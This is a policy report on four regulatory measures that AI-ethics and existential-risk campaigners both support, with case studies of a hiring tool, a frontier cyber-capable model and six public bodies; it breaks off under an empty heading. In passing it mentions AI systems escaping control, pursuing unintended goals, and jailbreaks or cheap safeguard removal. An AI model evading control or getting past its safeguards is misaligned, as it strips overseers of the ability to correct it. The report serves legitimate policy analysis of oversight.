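# Common regulatory building blocks for AI: government expertise, measurement science, independent audits and incident reporting

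## The two camps and the four proposals

Many of the people who campaign for stricter government rules on artificial intelligence (AI) belong to one of two camps. The existential-risk camp worries mainly that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. A typical fear is loss of control, in which engineers build a system that outperforms them, it pursues a goal they never intended, and they cannot stop it. The ethics camp worries mainly about harm from AI already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse. One example is software that sifts job applications and marks down good candidates because of their sex or race. Yet people in both camps have asked governments for the same four things: expert staff, better methods of measuring AI systems, audits by outsiders and a duty to report incidents.

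The two camps have separate origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the first to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, with a strong influence from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. They trace the second to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. They also mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined whether a different set of 3,555 papers engaged with the other side's positions. They had a language model grade each paper, checked 272 of the grades by hand, and classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Only 32 papers attacked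 the other field outright. Both studies suggest that most specialists on each side ignore the other, though they cover researchers, who overlap only partly with the people who lobby governments.

### How the quarrel became public

The public argument began in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The letter urged all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It listed "loss of control of our civilization" among the dangers.

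Their first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted regulators to address harms that were already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking data without permission, synthetic media was spreading, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people.

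Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that the harms people already suffer also need attention. But in June an editorial in the scientific journal Nature, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Price and Connelly (2023) replied to the editors in July with *Nature and the Machines*, which defended the concern with existential risk.

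### The shared list

A year later, in August 2024, *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) gave the clearest statement of what the camps might both want. Writing for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology named six policies that they thought could satisfy both "doomers" and "ethicists", for different reasons.

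Governments should hire people who understand AI, and pay them properly, because industry can otherwise move faster than its regulators or manipulate them. They should fund measurement science, since metrics at the time were not standardised and a marketing team could easily pick the flattering ones. Independent auditors should check AI companies, which should not be "grading their own homework". A government-funded public system with investigatory powers should track incidents, a task then left largely to volunteers. Developers of high-stakes systems should disclose information such as their training data and internal test results. Legislators should settle who is liable when AI causes harm, so that someone has a strong incentive to prevent it.

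Most of this had appeared before in documents from one camp or the other. The people who signed the pause letter also wanted capable regulators, robust auditing and certification, and liability for harm. The Future of Life Institute's policy brief *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), published the following month, recommended that national agencies require records of AI safety incidents, citing the arrest of an innocent person after a face-recognition error. In the other camp, the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, recommended compulsory independent audits and standardised reporting of real-world harm. Whether this overlap amounts to common ground is disputed, and how people acted when bills came up is a separate question.

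This report covers the first four of Arnold and Toner's six items. They belong together because each produces or uses information about AI systems, and none settles by itself what the law should forbid. A test can show that a hiring tool passes over women more often than men, but legislators or judges still have to decide how large a gap is unlawful. Liability works differently, by attaching a cost to harm. Disclosure is more similar to the four because it also moves information out of companies, but that information is the company's own account. The four measures give outsiders some means of checking or interpreting that account.

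California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, a law on the most capable AI models, shows how far legislators can go while leaving mostly open what to forbid. Analysts for a California Assembly committee described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The developers choose the thresholds at which they treat a capability as dangerous.

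All four proposals respond to information asymmetry, meaning that the regulated company knows far more about its product than the regulator does. Arnold and Toner described this imbalance in 2024, and at least one developer has since put it in stronger terms. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". It also announced a plan to place outside evaluators within the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams.

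### Two systems to follow

A hiring tool and a model that can attack computer networks are useful test cases because the ethics camp usually worries about the first and the existential-risk camp about the second.

The hiring tool is a consequential system, meaning an AI system that affects a person's access to work, credit, housing, health care, benefits or liberty. Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a group of similar jobs. Software from an outside vendor scores each application and passes the best scorers to a recruiter, who never looks at the rest. The software need not be advanced. Before the British government's first AI Safety Summit, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) pointed out in *Seizing the 'AI moment'* that systems far behind the leading ones can cause unexpected harm when people use them in new settings. They also called testing before release one of the "building blocks"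 of any credible safety regime, useful against many risks.

The other example is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Davies and Birtwistle objected that there was no agreed way to tell which models qualify, and that the frontier moves. Legislators often avoid this problem by using training computation to define frontier models. Under the California law, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 elementary arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold may already miss some frontier models. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10^26 operations. The next day, backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the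 forum LessWrong, that this was bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computation. California's officials must recommend any changes to the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

Suppose a frontier model can break into a well-run computer network. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps by which such an ability leads to harm. A developer creates the ability, users gain access to it, and one of them uses it to attack, say, a power grid. The attack takes the grid offline, causing deaths or economic losses. A regulator could intervene at any of these steps, but only if it knows something about what the model can do and who has access to it.

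### What each proposal would contribute

*Government expertise* means staff in public bodies who understand AI systems well enough to question what companies tell them, and the pay, budgets and hiring rules needed to recruit and keep them. In the hiring case, a vendor might assure an official who enforces discrimination law that its software cannot discriminate between men and women because it never sees an applicant's sex. If she knows some statistics, she will realise that a career break or the name of a school can carry much the same information, and she will ask for the selection figures. An official who deals with the frontier model may read in the developer's report that its safeguards blocked every harmful request. He needs to know enough to ask who wrote the requests, how hard they tried to get past the safeguards, and whether anyone outside the company can obtain the model's weights,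 the numbers that determine its behaviour. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a small team with the weights can sometimes remove safeguards cheaply.

*Measurement science* is the study of how to measure AI systems so that other people can repeat the result, compare it across systems and trust that it captures the intended property. Its main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay in Asterisk by forecasters who disagree sharply about the future of AI, compares benchmarks to exams.

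Some of the measurements for the hiring tool are simple arithmetic. If 200 men and 200 women apply and the software passes 60 of the men and 36 of the women, the selection rates are 30% and 18%, so women pass at 0.6 times the rate of men. The ratio doesn't show whether the two groups were equally qualified or whether people with high scores turn out to be better at the job, and answering those questions requires a separate study.

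Measuring the frontier model is harder. Its success against a practice network will depend on the tools it has, the number of attempts it gets and whether anyone is defending. Developers have often relied on red teamers, who try to provoke a system into bad behaviour, but Arnold and Toner complained that this work does not create reproducible metrics. More exact metrics exist, but they may measure something else. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. This is valuable in research but does not reflect the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ a good deal in their ability to break into a network.

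A *third-party audit* is a check of a system or company against stated criteria by a body that is neither the developer nor its customer. Some, such as the AI Now Institute, a research group in the ethics camp, reserve the term for work by journalists, researchers and others who have no contract with the company they examine. An auditor of the hiring tool would recalculate the selection rates from real applicants' records and compare them with a standard that someone else has set. An auditor of the frontier model would check whether the developer ran the tests it reported and would independently try to bypass the safeguards.

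Both jobs depend on access, which companies can refuse. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, the researcher Deborah Raji found that many companies had become adept at dodging outside auditors, and that some had gone to court to stop them gathering data. Companies that agree to give access can still limit what evaluators publish. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that material had been redacted, but readers outside the company still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

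*Incident reporting* is a system, usually with a legal duty to report, through which companies or members of the public notify an authority of incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused harm or broke a control. Each law defines an incident differently. Some reporting systems also collect near misses, which are events that could foreseeably have become incidents but did not.

A woman whom the hiring tool rejects may not know that software scored her application, and she cannot see how other applicants fared, so the pattern emerges only when someone compares many cases. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Raji and colleagues, proposes a national system through which third parties could file complaints about algorithmic systems. Repeated complaints would guide auditors to the products most in need of inspection. Raji and colleagues add that some groups complain more readily than others,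 so whoever runs the system must allow for this and actively seek reports from minorities.

The developer of the frontier model may well be the first to learn that something has gone wrong, so a duty to report matters more there than a channel for complaints. California's law gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This duty would not normally cover the biased hiring tool, because legislators confined it to frontier models and mostly to bodily injury or damage on a catastrophic scale.

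## Why the two camps might agree, and objections to the claim

The claim that the existential-risk camp and the ethics camp share common ground rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Both camps lack reliable information about AI systems.
2. The same institutions can supply it to both.
3. People can support an institution for different reasons.
4. Joint support makes adoption likelier.

If all four are true, campaigners in both camps have a reason to work together for government expertise, measurement science, audits and incident reporting, even if they never agree on which dangers matter most.

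### What both camps need to know

There is good evidence that both camps feel they lack reliable information. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 163 papers, the small minority of their collection that engaged with the other field's positions or combined the two fields' concerns. They had a language model sort the arguments in these papers into 15 themes. The most common theme, that claims about safety need better evidence, came up in 75% of the ethics papers and 76% of the safety papers. These percentages are rough because they did not compare the model's sorting with an independent human reading. One ethics paper argued that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they measure. A safety paper found that probes, tools for reading a model's internal state, might detect whether a sentence contains a negation when they are supposed to detect whether it is true. Both problems concern construct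 validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure.

One set of institutions may not be able to serve both camps, because the camps want to know different things. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, ethics researchers mostly evaluate systems for fairness and outcomes for people, while safety researchers look for weak robustness, misuse and uncontrollable capabilities. The camps also use the word "explanation" differently. Ethics researchers often want one that a rejected applicant could act on, whereas many safety researchers want to trace the computation inside the model. Roytburg and Miller go further and call the empirical standards of the two fields "almost entirely disjoint".

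Someone who audits a hiring tool needs applicants' records and some knowledge of employment law, while someone who tests a frontier model's safeguards by attacking them needs skill in computer security. But both jobs can rely on most of the same support: a legal power to demand records, rules that stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor, a confidential channel for complaints, and officials who can tell a sound statistical claim from a weak one. So the second premise is more plausible for powers and procedures than for the tests themselves.

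A shared institution might also notice trade-offs that two separate ones would miss. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model's predictions against marginalised groups. An office that tested only for toxic output would record an improvement and miss the bias. Roytburg and Miller propose a benchmark that would catch such trade-offs by requiring a model both to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) and to meet standards of fairness between groups.

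### What counting papers can and cannot show

Neither of these studies measured support for policies, so it is worth looking at what they did measure.

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. Their co-authorship network leaves out everyone with only one paper, which cut 20,690 authors to 4,564. Five or fewer steps from co-author to co-author connect 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. The figure was 21.5% when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random over the same network, so the separation is real but moderate.

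They also describe the links between the fields as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors are on 58.0% of the shortest paths from one field to the other. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from a few prolific people who connect the whole network. Also, 51% of the 4,564 authors had publication records that matched keywords from both lists.

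Researchers tend to co-author papers with colleagues who share their methods, department or funding, and none of that determines which laws they would support. Two researchers who have never met can both want compulsory audits. Roytburg and Miller themselves say that they measured social and institutional separation, which does not necessarily mean that ideas fail to pass between the camps.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh came closer to the content of the disagreement. They took 1,775 ethics papers from that field's two main conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly it addresses the other field's positions) and integration (how far it combines the two fields' ideas). Of the 163 papers that scored 3 or more on either scale, 72 combined ideas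 without much engagement, 59 combined ideas and engaged directly, and the remaining 32 attacked the other field.

The scores are less reliable than the size of the collection suggests. In the hand check, the researchers' agreement with the model was at first only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 only after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own grades, so two readers working independently would probably agree less.

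From this they argue for work on "bridging problems", research problems that both fields face, while leaving aside whether the communities or their worldviews can be reconciled. Of the five opportunities they name, the largest is a joint account of what evaluations can establish. Another is public oversight, including audits and incident reporting. Of the 38 safety papers that both engaged and integrated, 13 argued that public oversight needs knowledge and enforceable authority. Only 1 of the 21 comparable ethics papers made that argument, compared with 7 of the 26 ethics papers that attacked the safety field. Ethics researchers do care about audits and have produced a substantial body of work on how to do them, but they seem to discuss oversight among themselves or when criticising the safety field.

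Shared vocabulary is a poor guide to agreement. About a third of both the cooperative and the hostile papers discuss moral reasoning in AI systems. For 14 of the 15 themes, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no significant difference between the cooperative, hostile and coexisting papers in how often the theme came up. The samples are small, but they suggest that hostile and cooperative papers largely cover the same topics.

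### Agreement without a shared theory

People can support the same institution for different reasons. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) argued that law is possible among people who disagree about basic values because they often reach *incompletely theorised agreements*. They settle on a result, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, without settling the deeper theory that would justify it. For example, one person wants to protect endangered species because humans have duties to nature, another because species keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure plant may turn out to contain a medicine. All three can support the same statute. Sunstein (1995) observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when people get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

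Sunstein also described agreements in which people share a general principle but disagree about cases. Almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion. "AI should be safe" is an agreement of this kind. A rule that developers must report certain events to a certain office by a certain deadline is much closer to the agreements on particulars that interested Sunstein most. Someone in the existential-risk camp might support the rule to get early warning of systems that evade control, and someone in the ethics camp might support it to create a record that injured people can use in court, without either having to persuade the other.

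In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy two years before the pause letter. They thought it suited cases where nobody is likely to resolve the underlying dispute soon, but both sides want an urgent practical problem addressed. Their candidates included norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, and policies against AI-enabled disinformation. They admitted that others might dispute whether AI policy is urgent and the debates behind it intractable. The idea is also harder to apply to campaigns than to courts. Sunstein developed it mainly for judges, who have to decide the cases in front of them, whereas a campaigner who dislikes the details of a bill can simply oppose it.

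An incompletely theorised agreement differs from a compromise, which *The Procedural Value of Compromise* (Rouméas, 2021) treats as a practice of reciprocal concessions. An ethics group and a safety group would be compromising if the ethics group dropped its demand for a ban on face recognition in return for the safety group's support for bias audits, because each would have given up something or accepted something it did not want. Two groups that both wanted incident reporting from the start have nothing to concede on that point. Real coalitions would probably need both, first agreeing that companies should report incidents and then bargaining over which incidents count.

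It also differs from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, though Stix and Maas note broad similarities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains that in an overlapping consensus, citizens with different worldviews all endorse a shared conception of justice, each for reasons from their own worldview, and normally let it outweigh their other values. Sunstein thought the two ideas "far from the same". He was interested in how people can agree on cases despite disagreeing on general principles, and he took Rawls to be more interested in agreement on abstractions among people who disagree on cases. People can support the four AI proposals without sharing a conception of justice or ranking incident reporting above their other values.

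The modest version may be less durable. Rawls (1987), in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, argued that an arrangement based only on group interests is a *modus vivendi*, which lasts only as long as circumstances favour it. If one AI camp gained influence with a government, it would need the other less. It might still support a shared incident office, but only if it valued the office itself and not just the alliance.

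An agreement much like the ones Sunstein described appeared in November 2025 between two groups of AI forecasters. One group wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and expects AI to transform the world radically within about a decade, with progress speeding up once AI systems automate AI research. The other wrote *AI as Normal Technology* and expects gradual change, more like the spread of electricity. Their joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), grew out of a workshop where some of them spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote a first draft, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

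The essay covers all four measures in some form. It calls for governments to build technical expertise, for independent auditors to evaluate frontier systems regularly during training and at the end of it, and for information about safety incidents to reach the public quickly. It also supports safe harbours, which are legal promises that independent researchers who test systems in good faith will face reduced or no penalties. Its authors were working together on metrics that would help show which group's forecast was coming true.

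None of this required them to agree about the future. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything humans can. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least another 50 years, and a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has a section on why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find. The group's recommendations also do not depend heavily on the forecasts they shared. They all expected that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction proved wrong in 2026, when AI systems began to prove long-open mathematical conjectures, but the error does not weaken the argument for independent auditors.

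Still, only a handful of individuals agreed, and their differences do not quite match those between the two camps. Kapoor and Narayanan are sceptical of rapid transformation, but that does not make them representatives of campaigners against discrimination or surveillance. The essay's demands on developers also concern frontier AI, so they would not cover an employer's hiring tool.

### Whether joint support helps

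The last premise, which is about politics, has the least support. Arnold and Toner write that unlikely allies can have outsize influence in Washington, but give no evidence. Stix and Maas acknowledge assuming that a united community has more influence than a divided one, and they offer three historical cases.

In the early 2000s, nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly, most famously in a 2003 debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley. Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to get politicians to engage with responsible development. By contrast, biologists and lawyers who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems maintained close agreement on concrete goals and built links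 with officials and Soviet scientists. Their work helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

These three chosen cases are suggestive, but they can't show how often united campaigns fail or divided ones succeed. The missile case may even suggest the opposite, because those scientists spread a new understanding of how nuclear deterrence works and so had much more of a shared theory than the two AI camps do. Broad public support doesn't settle the matter either. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*'s organisers published a poll that tested several issues and found none on which most Trump voters or most Harris voters preferred fast development with minimal regulation, but legislators often decline to pass measures that voters like.

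### Four objections

Critics could reply that the camps agree on words but want different systems covered. "Independent audits of high-risk AI" might mean audits of hiring and credit software to one campaigner and audits of a few frontier developers to another. A computation threshold leaves out almost all software that screens job applications. A law that applies only when a system makes a decision about a person might miss a dangerous unreleased model. Stix and Maas warned that a carelessly drafted agreement might settle on vague principles and hide the dispute. Sunstein noticed something similar in administrative law, where legislators have often managed to create large agencies only by agreeing on words such as "feasible" or "reasonable", which left the real choices to people who were not party to the agreement.

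A coalition can answer this objection by specifying what the law covers. One statute could give an incident office two lists of reportable events, one for consequential systems and one for frontier models, with the same staff and the same protection for people who report. I think this is a good answer for incident reporting, since a second list costs little compared with a second office. It is less convincing for audits, where the records, skills and standards differ so much that a shared law may amount to two separate laws in one statute. In either case, the camps have to negotiate the scope before they can know whether they agree.

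Another worry is that *money and staff are finite*, and expertise acquired for one purpose won't automatically be used for another. Suppose a new AI office can afford 30 specialists. If it hires 25 to test whether frontier models can attack computer networks, it has five left to cover employment, credit, housing, health care and everything else. Roytburg and Miller describe a more general version, the "distraction argument" that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes talent and funding away from harms that marginalised people already suffer. They add that landmark international reports on AI safety have concentrated on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics have the opposite gap.

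But concern about existential risk is not the only thing that crowds out current harms. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, speakers at the February 2025 summit told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction, yet discussion of current harms was also "notably muted". Stix and Maas also argue that some present problems make a society more vulnerable to later ones, so work on them can serve both camps. Still, one summit doesn't show that the 30 posts will be divided fairly. Legislators could reserve part of the budget for each kind of system and publish how the office spends its time, which would at least make any crowding out visible.

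The third objection, which seems to me the most serious, is that *procedural measures can replace substantive limits*. A vendor might commission an annual audit, file every report on time and go on selling a tool that many people think nobody should use. Politicians could point to the paperwork as proof that they had acted. Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, made a related complaint about the US Senate's nine "insight forums" on AI, calling them a "stalling tactic" and saying that a long list of proposals was no substitute for enforceable law. They were criticizing closed meetings rather than legally required audits, but weak audits could delay substantive limits in the same way. Stix and Maas warn that agreeing early on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh likewise accept that confrontation may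 sometimes be more useful than bridging the divide, if bridging it would dilute meaningful governance.

Supporters of the four measures can point out that regulators usually need information to enforce limits. A regulator cannot enforce a maximum gap between selection rates without knowing the rates, or stop the release of a dangerous model without some way of finding out that it is dangerous. People who support procedures can also ask for more. Kapoor and colleagues also said that current AI systems must not have autonomous control over critical systems, including nuclear weapons and government decision-making. Space War, a news site, reported a call to ban legal personhood for AI and to hold technology executives criminally liable if their products cause serious harm. The call coincided with an $8 million advertising campaign by the Future of Life Institute.

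That shows that campaigners can want both, but legislators may still pass only the easier half. Much depends on whether a measure has consequences, such as whether a failed audit keeps a product off the market or only produces a document. A group that cares mainly about limits could reasonably support an audit law only if failing the audit has consequences.

Finally, *agreement between two advocacy groups does not show that a measure works*. Both could be mistaken, just as three people can agree on a law to protect an endangered species and the species can still die out because the law protects the wrong stretch of river. Both may also benefit from the measure, since people from each camp are well placed to take the new jobs in government offices and auditing firms.

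This is correct, but it damages the common-ground argument only if someone uses that argument to show that the measures work. The argument is about which measures both camps could support and perhaps get adopted. We can learn a little more from agreement between people with opposed forecasts. If people who expect transformation by 2030 and people who expect slow change both want expert staff in government, the case for hiring them probably doesn't depend on who is right about the timing. But only the record of such staff and audits can show whether the staff would catch a misleading safety report, or whether an audit would lead an employer to drop a biased tool.

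## Government expertise: what it consists of and what it changes

People often use the word "capacity" to cover four things: technical knowledge, money and computing power, access to models, and legal authority. A government can have any of these without the others. An official who knows enough to question a developer's claims about its safeguards may still be unable to check them, because running her own test takes money, computers and access to the model. If the result is bad, she also needs the legal authority to act on it.

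In *Foundations for the future*, a blueprint for new AI institutions, Stix (2021) divided capacity into people and infrastructure. Two years later, Britain and the United States set up teams to test frontier models, and their experience since then is a good reason to treat access and authority separately.

### Six bodies with different gaps

The *UK AI Security Institute* is the best equipped of the new bodies. It is a research organisation within Britain's science ministry and dates from November 2023. It had about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical, according to its June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*. The institute reports £66 million a year in funding and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*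 (2026).

Developers often let the institute test models before release, but they decide what to share. In the spring of 2026 the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public for fear of what it could do to computer networks. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reported that the institute has no regulatory power and that its researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models. The institute, however, claims "privileged access" to developers' approaches.

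The arrangement broke down in September 2026. The US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. The Trump administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and on 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models.

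*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days and points out that only legislation could give the institute the power to compel access. Even legislation might not secure access, because a developer ordered by Britain to hand over a model and by the US to withhold it would probably obey the US. Earlier in 2026, according to Stan, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

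The American counterpart sits within NIST, the federal standards agency. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its mandate changed mostly in 2025, when it became industry's main contact point for testing and took on the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The current mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is largely the 2025 version with "SI" in place of "AI".

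The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST describes its teams as small, and companies take part voluntarily. The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead it. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department then replaced him with Chris Fall. Fall resigned in July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the director of NIST would also serve as acting head. The centre still had no permanent head in November.

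Two members of Congress, one from each party, have asked why the centre began publishing less. In June 2026 Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter about reports that the centre had been directed to stop releasing its findings on frontier models. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that the centre no longer published information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In late 2026, however, NIST was still listing new guidance from the centre, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks.

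The American centre has no authority, but it has some of the knowledge that the White House needs to use its own. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, Reuters reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where an official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings. That could happen even if, as others thought possible, working closer to the president brought the centre prominence and money.

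The *EU AI Office*, part of the European Commission, has the strongest formal powers over frontier models. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many of them worked on research funding and industrial policy. Under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through outside experts, and require access through a programming interface or to the source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so there is little record of how well the staff can use them.

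California's Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise prepares for earthquakes and wildfires, receives incident reports and summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office has no right to test a model, and only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this design as a deliberate bargain. The state trusts companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions, and it empowers public bodies to verify what they say. The report adds that California will have to strengthen its means of evaluation. Otherwise, the state could end up only filing the documents it receives.

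New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models that takes effect on 1 January 2027, places the new DIGIT office (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust) within the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services. The office can issue rules, and large developers must file disclosures with it and pay towards its running costs. It has no track record yet. Bank supervisors have long charged the firms they examine and read confidential material, but they rarely have to judge whether someone has tested a neural network properly.

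The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel evidence from AI companies without an AI law because it relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which applies to almost any company that sells to the public. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

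That ban covers both of the running examples. A vendor deceives its customers if it advertises its hiring tool as free of bias while knowing otherwise, and so does a developer that exaggerates its safeguards. In 2023 the FTC used the same power to bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after the company's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. But the agency usually acts after the conduct has occurred, and it has to connect that conduct to deception or injury. In 2024 it had about 1,300 staff and a budget of about $426 million to cover all its work, from mergers to telephone scams. It can subpoena thousands of pages of test logs, but it still needs staff who can understand them.

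| Body | Staff and money | Access to models | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About 200 staff; £66 million a year before the October 2026 increase | Early, by agreement | None over developers |
| CAISSI (US) | Small teams; $10 million a year | Early, by agreement | None over developers |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand it | Orders and fines, through the Commission |
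| California Office of Emergency Services | A general emergency agency | Reports and summaries only | Receives reports; attorney general sues |
| New York DIGIT office | New; developers share the cost | Reports and disclosures | Can issue rules |
| US Federal Trade Commission | About 1,300 staff for all its work in 2024 | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | General consumer protection law |

The two bodies with the most experience of testing frontier models have also narrowed their focus. When the British institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025, the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American centre concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Neither would examine the hiring tool. This gives some support to the ethics camp's worry that money for "AI expertise" goes mainly to the other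 camp's problems, although the British institute does study how chatbots influence people's political opinions.

### Ways to obtain expertise, and what they cost

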